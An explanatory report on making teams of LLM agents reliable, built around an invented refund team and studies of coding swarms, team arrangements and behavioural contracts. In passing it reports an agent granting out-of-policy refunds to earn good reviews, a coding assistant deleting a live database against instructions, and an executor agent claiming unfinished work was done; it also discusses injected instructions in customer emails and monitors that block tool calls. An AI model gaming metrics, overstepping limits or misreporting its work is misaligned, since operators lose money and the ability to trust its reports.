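# Keeping teams of LLM agents consistent, predictable and true to their purpose

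## Agents, teams of agents and what it means to rely on them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM run in a loop. It reads its context (all the text available to it at that moment), calls tools such as a database search or a payment system, sees the results and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Some now use teams, which are two or more agents working on a shared task. A swarm is a large team whose agents run in parallel with little human direction of each step.

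Unlike most office software, an agent can produce different outputs from the same input, which engineers call non-determinism. A payroll program produces the same payslip each time it gets the same timesheet, but an agent that gets the same complaint twice may look up different records and come to a different decision, or reach the same decision at three times the cost. In a team, one agent's output becomes another agent's input, so a small early difference can grow or disappear. Whoever runs the team has to find out which happens and whether it matters for the job.

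### One refund, step by step

A customer writes to a shop that a £38 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. A single agent handles the claim. Its model cannot open a database or move money by itself, so it depends on the harness, the ordinary software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and permissions and runs the loop. The harness assembles the first context from the shop's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's message, and sends it to the model.

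In its first reply, the model asks to look up the order. The programmer Simon Willison uses a weather tool to show how simple the mechanism is. The model writes a short, marked piece of text that names the tool and the city. The harness extracts that text from the reply, runs the lookup and adds the temperature to the prompt as more text. For the kettle, the harness queries the order database and adds that the customer paid £38 by card and that the kettle was delivered 12 days ago. Then it calls the model again with everything so far. In its second reply, the model requests the policy on damaged goods, which grants a refund within 30 days of delivery. In its third, it asks the payment tool to return £38 to the card. The fourth reply contains a message to the customer and no tool request, so the loop ends. This whole process is one run, and the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and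 results is its trace.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each call lengthens the prompt, and a model can handle only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The agent then continues without any details that the list leaves out.

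The loop stops when the model stops calling tools, which may not be when the job is done. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports the engineer Clement Pang's observation that models often stop early because they treat unfinished work as finished. The closing message is also only part of the output. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has changed, and in the same way a refund agent's main product is the £38 it pays back. The message "Your refund is on its way" is weak evidence that the money moved, and the payment log is much stronger evidence.

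### When several agents share the work

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), uses the term "multi-agent system" when more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents may be linked by a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write.

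The running example is an invented team of five agents that handles 1,000 refund claims a day for a shop. The coordinator takes in each claim, divides the work and combines the results. The record reader looks up the order, the payment and the delivery. The policy checker decides whether the shop's policy grants a refund, and how much. The payer prepares the payment, and the reviewer compares it with the claim and the record. The payer sends the money only if the reviewer approves the payment. The team's purpose is to pay each customer exactly what the refund policy grants. The only act the shop forbids outright is sending money to any account other than the one that paid for the order.

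When this team handles the kettle claim, the policy checker never opens the order database. It gets a message from the record reader, "delivered 12 days ago", which enters its context as text, just as a tool result would. If the record reader had mistaken the dispatch date for the delivery date, the policy checker could have applied the policy correctly and still refused a valid claim.

Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of the four agents before the reviewer makes an error on 1 percent of claims, and the errors are independent, then 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent, of claims reach the reviewer free of error, and about 39 a day arrive with at least one.

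The reviewer may not catch those 39 if it runs on the same model as the other agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on one model came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests; one run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. These are laboratory set-ups with near-identical agents, and Anthropic expects more variety outside them. Still, a reviewer that runs on the same model as the policy checker and reads the same misleading message is a poor check on its decisions.

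Splitting the facts between agents can also lead a team to worse decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option, while individual agents held the decisive facts. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose the right option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right close to 100 percent of the time. The experimenters arranged the facts to mislead, so nobody should expect a gap that large in refund work, but a refund team could also fail to use information that its agents hold.

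Sharing files causes different problems. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had swarms of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents wrote the code. Two planners sometimes built the same idea in different places without detecting the overlap, and planners that were aware of each other blocked one another with competing edits. Cursor had the agents record their decisions in shared design documents and linked the code to those documents. Every configuration of the revised swarm passed the whole test suite, while the older swarm got stuck in its own conflicting edits. Cursor was testing its own product and changed several things at once, so the test cannot show how much the documents contributed.

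A year earlier, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had made the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They argued this from how such systems work, and Anthropic's experiments now add some quantitative evidence.

### Where teams of agents are now at work

AI laboratories have carried out the largest runs. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time, settling one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started, and exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on it. Axios'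 *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at "millions of dollars".

It is unclear how much using 10,000 agents mattered. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gives the multi-agent work less than a tenth of the credit and the strength of the model the rest, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (October 2026). A thousand agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI has not run the comparison because it costs too much.

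Ordinary companies use agents on a far smaller scale. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and concluded that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately. The main exception is coding, where commercial agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. In customer service, one agent may route a query to a specialist agent, but often only one of them is active at a time.

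The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations between April and June 2026, and 15 percent said their organisation used multiple orchestrated agents at scale. Deloitte included only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies must be lower. Some of the 15 percent may also be referring to the simple hand-offs that Reid and colleagues describe. Use is growing mostly in customer service, IT and engineering.

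Companies don't keep every agent they deploy. In a survey of more than 2,500 leaders commissioned by the communications company Sinch, nearly two-thirds had agents running, and 74 percent had shut down or rolled back an agent in customer service (ITPro, *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*). Sinch sells products in this market, so the figure deserves some caution, but it fits with *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), which reports that Adobe, Salesforce and two other large companies were turning to fewer, more targeted deployments. A refund team of five agents is therefore a little more elaborate than most of what companies run today.

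### Correct, consistent, predictable, faithful

People who call an agent reliable may mean any of four things. A run is correct when it produces the right outcome, for example when the policy grants £38 and the customer gets £38. Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes, actions and costs are across repeated runs of the same task. Predictability is how well one can tell, in advance or from the agent's stated confidence, whether a run will succeed. Faithfulness is how well the agent's actions serve the purpose its owner gave it and comply with the owner's prohibitions.

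Suppose the payer refunds the list price instead of the price the customer paid, so a customer who paid £40 for a lamp listed at £50 always gets £50 back. The payer is consistent, but it is wrong on every discounted order. Rerunning the same claim would never expose the error, because every run gives the same result. Once somebody has spotted the error, the failure is predictable, and a one-line rule can hold back refunds on discounted orders until the shop has fixed the payer.

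Two policy checkers can each decide 90 percent of claims correctly but fail in different ways. The first fails on every claim with foreign receipts, a tenth of the total, and on no others. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any claim. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not distinguish such agents. The shop can send foreign receipts to a member of staff and leave the rest to the first checker, but it can't pick out in advance the claims that the second will get wrong. If the second checker runs one claim five times, the chance of five correct decisions is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Rabanser and colleagues' framework covers consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

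An inconsistent agent can still be predictable. For example, a record reader might read blurred scans correctly on about half its runs but report low confidence on the runs it gets wrong, so staff can take those over. Another record reader might misread the same 20 scans every time and report 95 percent confidence on all of them. It is consistent, but nothing in its output shows staff which scans to check.

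Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to judge from a dashboard. TinyFish retells a case from an IBM security executive in which a customer-service agent gave a customer a refund and the customer left a good review. The agent then began to grant refunds outside the policy to get more good reviews. Review scores and satisfaction went up, and the monitoring showed no problem. The story is second-hand and has no figures, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

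An agent can also pay the right amount and still be unfaithful. Suppose the kettle buyer's card has expired, the buyer emails to ask for the money to go to a new account, and the payer agrees. The right person may well get exactly £38, but the payer has done the one thing the shop forbade, and next time the email may come from a thief. Real agents have broken similar rules. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. An agent can also be faithful but wrong, like the policy checker misled by a dispatch date, which did what the shop wanted with the facts it had.

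### Relying on an agent for an action

For someone running a team, trusting an agent means relying on it for a given action, and it takes evidence about that action to justify the trust. We can't answer "Do we trust the payer?" until someone names the action. We might trust it to return £38 to the card that paid, but not to send £3,800 or change the account on file.

A high average score does not show that a team can be relied on, because it counts all failures alike. If the team gets 99 percent of its 1,000 daily claims right, ten go wrong each day. If each of those ten is a refund that falls £1 short, the shop pays £10 a day to correct them, or £3,650 a year. A single £5,000 refund sent to a stranger's account costs more than that. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic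 harm in the remaining 1 percent would still have a high average score.

A good record in one task also doesn't show that an agent can be relied on in others. LLM agents are very capable in some areas and weak in others nearby, and Reid and colleagues (in the 2026 report) observe that they do best where software can check the output and errors surface quickly, as in programming. If the record reader has done ten thousand correct lookups, each of which the shop can check against its database, the shop has good reason to rely on it for lookups but hardly any reason to let it judge whether a customer's story is true. Even within one task, a record may not apply to every case. If the payer has only handled refunds under £100, where a fraudster has little to gain, its clean record may not show how it would handle larger claims.

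The same holds for evidence from outside the team. A reviewer that finds every planted error when it works alone with the full file may find fewer when it works from three other agents' summaries, as the groups in Anthropic's hiring exercise suggest. The shop therefore has to test the reviewer in its role within the team.

Anthropic notes that trust between people is conditional in much this way, and that institutions help keep it conditional. Courts, for example, discount the testimony of an interested party but protect a lone witness. Agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, so whoever runs the team has to set the conditions for trust. In the refund team, the reviewer might accept the record reader's word for a delivery date but insist on seeing the original payment record before any money is sent.

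## Deciding whether to use several agents and how to arrange them

A single agent settled the kettle claim in four replies. The refund team does the same job with more model calls and more messages, and each extra message can introduce a mistake, so the shop needs a good reason to run a team. Some kinds of work do give a strong reason to use one. The evidence comes mainly from one large experiment and from engineers who built big teams in 2026 and described what went wrong.

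### Five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish five arrangements by which agents can send messages to which.

In the single arrangement, one agent does everything in one loop. It sends no messages to other agents, and nobody else checks its work.

In the independent arrangement, three agents do the same task without seeing each other's work, and each sends its answer to an aggregator. Kim and colleagues' aggregator joins the answers together without comparing them or counting votes, so the answers aren't checked at all. Their results for independent teams don't carry over to teams that take a majority vote, which is a different arrangement.

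A centralized team has a coordinator and three workers. The coordinator gives each worker part of the task, checks what they send back and hands out more work, for up to five rounds. The workers never message one another. A decentralized team has no coordinator. Its three agents send their answers to each other, criticise them over three rounds and settle on a joint answer. A hybrid team is a centralized team whose workers can also exchange some messages directly.

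The refund team doesn't exactly match any of the five. Its coordinator divides the work, as in a centralized team, but the record reader passes the delivery date straight to the policy checker, and the agents work one after another instead of in parallel.

### What happened when the arrangements competed

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), and eight of the nine on two more. They tried five arrangements for each pairing of model and benchmark, giving 260 configurations. Every configuration had the same tools, task prompts and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Three agents had to share the budget that a single agent would have, so the study tests the effect of the arrangement rather than of using more tokens.

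The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team. For example, +81% on financial analysis means success rose from 35 to 63 percent.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
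| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Centralized teams on financial analysis had the largest gain, 80.8 percent, and independent teams on crafting had the largest loss, 70.0 percent. The average change across all the benchmarks and all four kinds of team is −0.3 percent. The rows for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are based on only 20 tasks per configuration, so any single score in them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

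The traces help explain the gap between finance and crafting. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did anything useful, and much of the budget went to messages.

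On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searched sources one at a time, starting with the news and the company's filings, and didn't cover enough of them. The centralized team assigned one agent to the news and regulators, one to the filings and one to the likely effects on the business. Each could start without waiting for another's result. Kim and colleagues give the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), so the likely explanation for the different results is that crafting steps depend on each other and finance steps mostly don't.

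Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to all 260 results and used it to derive a threshold. They conclude that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks, adding agents lowers the success rate, because there is less room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead. The rule matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in bug fixing and command-line work.

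I would be a mistake to treat 45 percent as a hard limit.

The threshold is a rule of thumb, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble each other. When Kim and colleagues allow for that, the term behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). The term that stays significant is the single agent's success rate, mostly because tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for a team. Workbench is an exception in their data, because the single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time and decentralized teams still did slightly better, at 66 percent.

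The equation explains about 37 percent of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so the measures of coordination add very little. The equation is better at ranking arrangements on a familiar benchmark, where it correctly predicted the best one in 87 percent of held-back cases.

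The equation did worse when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web research. For each model, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would do best. The best team still beat the single agent each time, by 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and by about 40 percent for the two Gemini models. Even these models are now old, and the study has no results for models such as GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, which Cursor was using by July 2026.

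None of the six benchmarks includes a customer, either. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) addresses that gap and concludes that the burden of proof is on the multi-agent design when agents serve users. This paper is the closest match to refund work, and it favours starting with one agent.

Nobody has found a team size that is best in general. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, teams on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for application development at about eight, because teams of that size used the fewest tokens per agent. Total token use still rose with every agent added.

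### The 17-fold figure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. The first figure cannot mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed on 53 percent of tasks.

The two figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues measure wrong results separately, dividing the team's failure rate by the single agent's, and get about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall averages are similar. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate, and centralized teams failed on 54 percent, which is close to the single agent's rate. The two figures are easy to misread as measuring wrong results because the paper's introduction describes individual mistakes cascading to the final output.

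The trace-level amplification figure doesn't predict success well either. It has no significant effect of its own once the equation includes the other measures (p = 0.658), though it seems to matter more on tasks where the single agent already does well.

A coordinator that checks the work still seems to reduce some kinds of mistake. Single agents lost track of established facts at a rate of 16 to 25 percent, compared with 8 percent for centralized teams. Misunderstandings and clashes between agents occurred at a rate of 12 percent in hybrid teams, which have more routes for messages, and 2 percent in centralized teams.

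The checking takes more turns and tokens. Centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Their success rate was almost the same, but they had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens in all. The equal budgets evidently left something out, perhaps the messages between agents.

### Two large coding swarms

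A 4,800-token task fits easily into one agent's context, but the biggest coding projects don't, and their builders give a different reason for using many agents.

In early 2026, Cursor had a swarm of agents write a web browser from scratch. Its engineer Wilson Lin tried three arrangements that failed before a fourth worked. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the first, in which agents of equal rank chose their own tasks from a shared file. They spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also picked small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

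Lin then divided the work between a planner, an executor that led the workers, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that every cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and that agents heading in a bad direction couldn't correct course until the next one. So Lin dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went. The executor then had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and judge when the job was done. It went to sleep at random, did the workers' jobs itself, and said it had finished when it hadn't.

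The version that lasted has a root planner that is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without talking to other workers, and sends a single report to the planner that asked for the work. Lin also removed an "integrator" agent that had checked and merged everything, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

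This swarm ran for a week without intervention and at its peak made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour. Lin's posts mention hundreds of workers at once, while Willison quotes Cursor's engineer as saying the peak was about 2,000 agents. The browser mostly ran, but Lin later said it "fell far short of polished software".

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares the older and newer swarms that rebuilt SQLite that summer, both running on the model Grok 4.5. The old swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the new one's pace, but most of them seem to have been wasted. It had accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashes between changes to the same code) by the time Cursor paused it, while the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The most contested file had been touched by 1,173 agents in the old run.

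Lin suspects that the swarm helps mainly because each agent needs only a small context, and less because the agents work in parallel. The planner doesn't need the details of the code in its context, and workers don't need the whole project in theirs. Kim and colleagues see the same division as a drawback, because agents have to compress what they know into short messages. Both can be right, depending on the length of the task. The SQLite runs used between 2.6 and 14.7 billion tokens, according to The Decoder, which is far more than a single context can hold, but a short task gains nothing from dividing the context. However, Lin compared one swarm with another and gives no graded result for a single agent on the same job.

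The other well-documented case is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translated more than half a million lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The Decoder puts the cost at about $165,000. Anthropic owns Bun, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

The job suited a swarm unusually well. The old program had 1,448 files that agents could translate separately, and an existing test suite with a million checks could show whether the new version behaved like the old one. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning. They caught memory errors in code that looked plausible and had passed the compiler.

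### A program or a model as coordinator

Cursor's planners are LLMs, whereas Sumner's coordinator was mostly ordinary code. It was a loop that took the next task from a list, started the agents in a fixed order and passed their output along. Sumner had Claude write about 50 of these loops and change them when something went wrong, but each loop ran as written once it had started.

A program can be much smaller than that. In *Caucus V1*, Meiklejohn (2026) uses Python code to alternate between an agent that writes code and another that reviews it, until the reviewer approves or the loop reaches a safety limit. Without the limit, two agents that keep disagreeing could spend money all night. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes an even smaller program, a short script that restarted each of 16 agents whenever it finished.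 The agents chose their own next tasks. Over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they wrote a compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system, although towards the end new features often broke old ones.

A program runs the steps in the same order every time. Engineers can read and test it, and it uses no tokens. It can't wrongly conclude that the work is complete and stop early, as Lin's executor did. But it can only divide the work in ways its writer foresaw. Nobody could have listed all the parts of a browser in advance, so for that project a planner that can study the work and revise its plan is worth the extra variation between runs.

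None of these engineers ran the same job with both an LLM and a program as coordinator, so the choice between them rests on reasoning and experience. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the coordinator was always an LLM, so some of those 27.7 turns were its own. Using a program as coordinator would have avoided those turns.

The evidence conflicts on whether an LLM coordinator needs the strongest model. Cursor's cheapest SQLite run used a strong planner with inexpensive workers and cost $1,339, while a run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565 for similar quality. In Kim and colleagues' web-research tests, centralized teams did better with the strong model in the workers' role, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points, which is a small difference on 100 tasks. The results may differ because Cursor's planners wrote instructions detailed enough for a weaker model to follow, while web research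 leaves more of the judgement to the worker.

### When agents overwrite each other's work

Suppose the kettle buyer emails twice, and the shop's system opens two claims. Two runs of the refund team each look up the order, find that nobody has refunded it, and pay £38. Every agent acted correctly on what it had read, but what the second run had read was out of date by the time it paid. Coding agents have the same problem when two of them edit the same file and the later save overwrites the earlier one.

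A lock prevents this by letting only one agent at a time use a record. Whether it works depends on how much it covers and who enforces it. Cursor's agents shared one lock for the whole task file, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Some failed to release the lock, and others changed the file without taking it. Carlini's agents each claimed one task by adding a small file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git forced the later one to choose again.

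Locks can't help when there is only one task to claim. When Carlini's 16 agents started compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, build most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler build the rest. Each agent got a different selection of files, so they found different bugs.

Another method lets all agents read freely but rejects an agent's update if the record has changed since that agent read it. Cursor found this more robust than locks. For refunds, the check has to happen before the money is sent, so the team first marks the order "refund in progress" and pays only if the database accepts that update.

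Separate copies of the code keep one agent's half-finished work away from the others. Sumner learned this about two minutes into his first full run, when the agents were sharing one folder. One agent ran a git command that sets aside all unsaved changes, another brought them back, and then a third command discarded changes regardless of who had made them. Bun's code was too large to give each of the 64 agents its own copy, so he made four copies, put 16 agents on each, and told the agents not to use those commands.

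Copies only postpone conflicts until someone combines them, so merges need checks. Carlini added automatic tests that stopped new changes from breaking working code. Cursor found that workers resolved their own conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own, so it gave that job to a neutral agent. A check can also be too strict. When Lin required every commit to the browser to be free of errors, one typo could stall the whole swarm because many agents tried to fix it at once. He then accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a clean-up before release. A shop can't accept a steady rate of payment errors, because it may never get the money back.

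Fixed message formats reduce misunderstandings between agents. The record reader has to fill in an order number, a dispatch date and a delivery date instead of writing a sentence such as "delivered 12 days ago", and the harness rejects a message with a missing field or an impossible date. Separate date fields make the record reader less likely to pass on the dispatch date as the delivery date. If it still does, the harness will accept the message because the format is correct. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) develops a theory of typed connections of this kind between agents, which rule out certain faulty links before anything runs.

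### Choosing an arrangement for the refund team

The shop should start with one agent that has all the tools and test it on old claims for which staff know the right outcome. If the results are good enough, the shop doesn't need to add more agents.

If they aren't, the next question is how the work divides. A refund decision needs the order, then the policy, then the payment, and each step uses the result of the one before. This makes it much more like crafting a wall than analysing a merger. A claim also takes only a few replies, so the agent's context won't fill up. The shop doesn't need a team for speed either, because it can run many single agents at once, each on its own claim. The occasional unusual claim, such as an order with damaged goods from ten suppliers, might be worth splitting.

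There are still two good reasons to separate some of the work. First, the customer's message may come from a thief and contain instructions meant for the agent, so the agent that reads it shouldn't be able to send money. The harness can restrict the payment tool to a separate agent and pass that agent only an order number and an amount. Second, a separate reviewer can check the decision before payment. A reviewer that starts with an empty context and opens the payment record itself, much as Sumner's reviewers saw only the code, is more likely to notice a mistake than an agent that has just reasoned its way to the decision.

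These benefits have to cover the cost. Suppose a single agent costs 5p a claim, or £50 a day for 1,000 claims. If a team takes 3.8 times as many turns, like Kim and colleagues' centralized teams, and costs rise in proportion, it will cost £190 a day. It then has to prevent an extra £140 of losses a day. It could do that by preventing four wrong payments of £35 in every 1,000 claims, or by stopping one £5,000 fraud a month. A trial on 500 old claims is too small to show whether the team achieves this, because four in 1,000 is only two in 500, a difference chance could easily produce. The shop needs a much larger trial, or one with many more difficult and fraudulent claims.

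A fair test compares the full team with a smaller one made up of an agent that decides the claim, a reviewer, and a program that makes the payment once the reviewer approves. If the full team does no better on the same claims, the shop should run the smaller one.

If the full team does perform better, its coordinator should be a program, since every claim goes through the same steps. The program can ask a model to sort incoming emails into refunds, exchanges and complaints, but the program's code determines the next step. It sends messages in a fixed format, allows only one open refund per item, and passes a claim to a member of staff if the reviewer has rejected it twice. The record reader, policy checker, payer and reviewer remain agents.

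The shop should repeat the comparison whenever it moves to a much stronger model. Of the three newer models Kim and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 performed best on its own and gained the least from a team.

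## Specifying the team's function and assigning responsibility for it

Once the shop has chosen its agents and a program to pass claims between them, it still has to write the team's specification, a document that tells the agents what the team is for, what it must never do and who decides when two aims conflict. A new employee on a refund desk would learn much of this from colleagues, but an agent has only its training and the text in its context. Song (2026) points out in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that a coding agent fills each gap in its instructions with its own assumption, which nobody reviews until it causes a failure. The assumption can also change between runs, so a vague specification tends to make a team less consistent.

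### A specification on one page

In Song's template, a specification lists what an agent must and must not do. It also separates three reasons for not finishing a job. The agent asks the customer if the request is unclear, holds back if evidence is missing, and hands the case to a person if the decision is too risky. Every specification has a named owner, and every rule keeps its number for good, so a test of rule 4 still refers to the right rule a year later. Song supports the method with worked examples and no controlled experiment, so it counts as engineering advice. The refund team's specification could be this short:

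1. The team pays each customer exactly what the refund policy grants.
2. No agent ever sends money to an account other than the one that paid for the order, whoever asks.
3. When aims conflict, rule 2 comes first, then the right amount, then speed, then cost. Good customer reviews are not an aim.
4. The record reader looks up the order, the payment and the delivery. It marks each record as found, absent, out of date or impossible to look up, and never guesses.
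5. The policy checker decides whether the policy grants a refund, and how much, and names the clause it relied on. If the customer's message is unclear, it asks the customer.
6. The payer prepares the payment and sends it only after the reviewer approves.
7. The reviewer answers for the whole claim, from the customer's message to the account number. It opens the original records itself, and it can stop any payment or send any step back.
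8. The team hands a claim to the refunds manager if a record is absent, out of date or impossible to look up, if the original account is closed, if the refund exceeds £100, if the policy does not cover the case, or if the reviewer has rejected the claim twice.
9. The refunds manager owns this document and settles anything it leaves open.

In the case of the kettle buyer whose card has expired, rules 2 and 8 bar the payer from using the new account, however reasonable the email sounds. The claim goes to the manager, who can phone the customer. Rule 3 mentions reviews because of the customer-service agent that began granting refunds outside the policy to get more reviews.

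Rule 4 comes from Song's point that missing evidence isn't evidence of absence. Suppose the delivery database times out and the record reader reports "no delivery". The policy checker may conclude that the kettle never arrived and grant a refund for a lost parcel. If the record reader must report either "absent" or "impossible to look up", the policy checker can't confuse the two.

### Rules a program can check

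Checking rule 2 takes no judgement. A program can compare the account number on the payment with the one on the order and refuse the payment if they differ. It can also check that the refund is no more than £100 and that the reviewer approved it before the payer sent it. A program can check only part of rule 5. It can confirm that the policy checker named a clause that exists and an amount no higher than the price paid, but it takes judgement to decide whether the clause covers a kettle that cracked after a week's use.

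For the parts that need judgement, Song has another LLM grade the run against written criteria as pass, fail or indeterminate. For safety rules, an indeterminate grade counts as a failure. However, *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judge models given the same inputs and definitions of failure can give different explanations of what went wrong. The shop should therefore have staff grade a sample of the same claims, and replace judgements with program checks where it can. For example, if the policy requires a photo of the damage, a program can at least check that the customer sent one.

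### Enforcing the rules while the team works

A behavioural contract is a specification that software can check at each step of a run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the idea to agents from Design by Contract, a method for ordinary software, and divides a contract into four parts. Preconditions must hold before the agent starts, for example that the order exists. Invariants must hold at every step, for example that the refund never exceeds the price paid. Governance policies limit the agent's actions, including which tools it can use and how much it can spend. The recovery part specifies what happens after the agent breaks a minor rule.

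Bhardwaj also separates hard rules from soft ones. Breaking a single hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft rule if it soon corrects itself. Because agents vary from run to run, the definition uses probabilities. An agent satisfies the contract if each of these conditions holds with probability at least *p*: it breaks no hard rule during the session, and whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within *k* steps.

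Suppose the shop has ten soft rules about the tone of messages and sets *p* at 0.99, δ at 0.1 and *k* at 2. If an agent starts following only eight of the ten, it has two steps to get back to nine. But a *p* of 0.99 is far too low for a hard rule about where the money goes, because it allows ten breaches a day.

Bhardwaj tested seven models as financial advisers in 420 sessions. In half of them, the agent had the contract in its prompt and was monitored. These agents kept 97.3 percent of hard rules on average, compared with 96.1 percent for the others, and the gain was statistically significant for only two of the seven models. They kept only 82.9 percent of soft rules, while the others kept 98.2 percent.

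Bhardwaj ran the same evaluator on sessions with contracts and on recorded sessions without them, and it found 6.15 soft violations per session with contracts and 0.1 without. Bhardwaj argues that the contract only revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is hard to accept, because the evaluator should have detected those violations in the sessions without contracts too. Either the contract made the agents worse at following the soft rules or the two measurements weren't equivalent. The experiment gives no reason to expect a contract to improve soft behaviour.

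Recovery depended heavily on the model. The monitor sent the agent one prompt that named the broken rules and asked for a correction. In 12-turn sessions this always worked for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only half the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 17 percent of the time for Mistral Large 3. The monitor logged breaches of hard rules but didn't block them, so a payment that broke a rule would already have gone through.

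Other designs check an action before it happens. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a monitor examines each proposed tool call and can block it, redirect it or refer it to a person. This is how the shop should enforce rule 2. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and requires a formal proof that the contract will still hold after the call. The proof is reliable only if it is based on an accurate description of the system. If a thief has already changed the account number in the order database, a payment to the thief passes. *Agent Contracts* (2026) limits the time and money an agent can use and counts delegated work toward the same budget, so an agent can't get around its limit by starting helpers.

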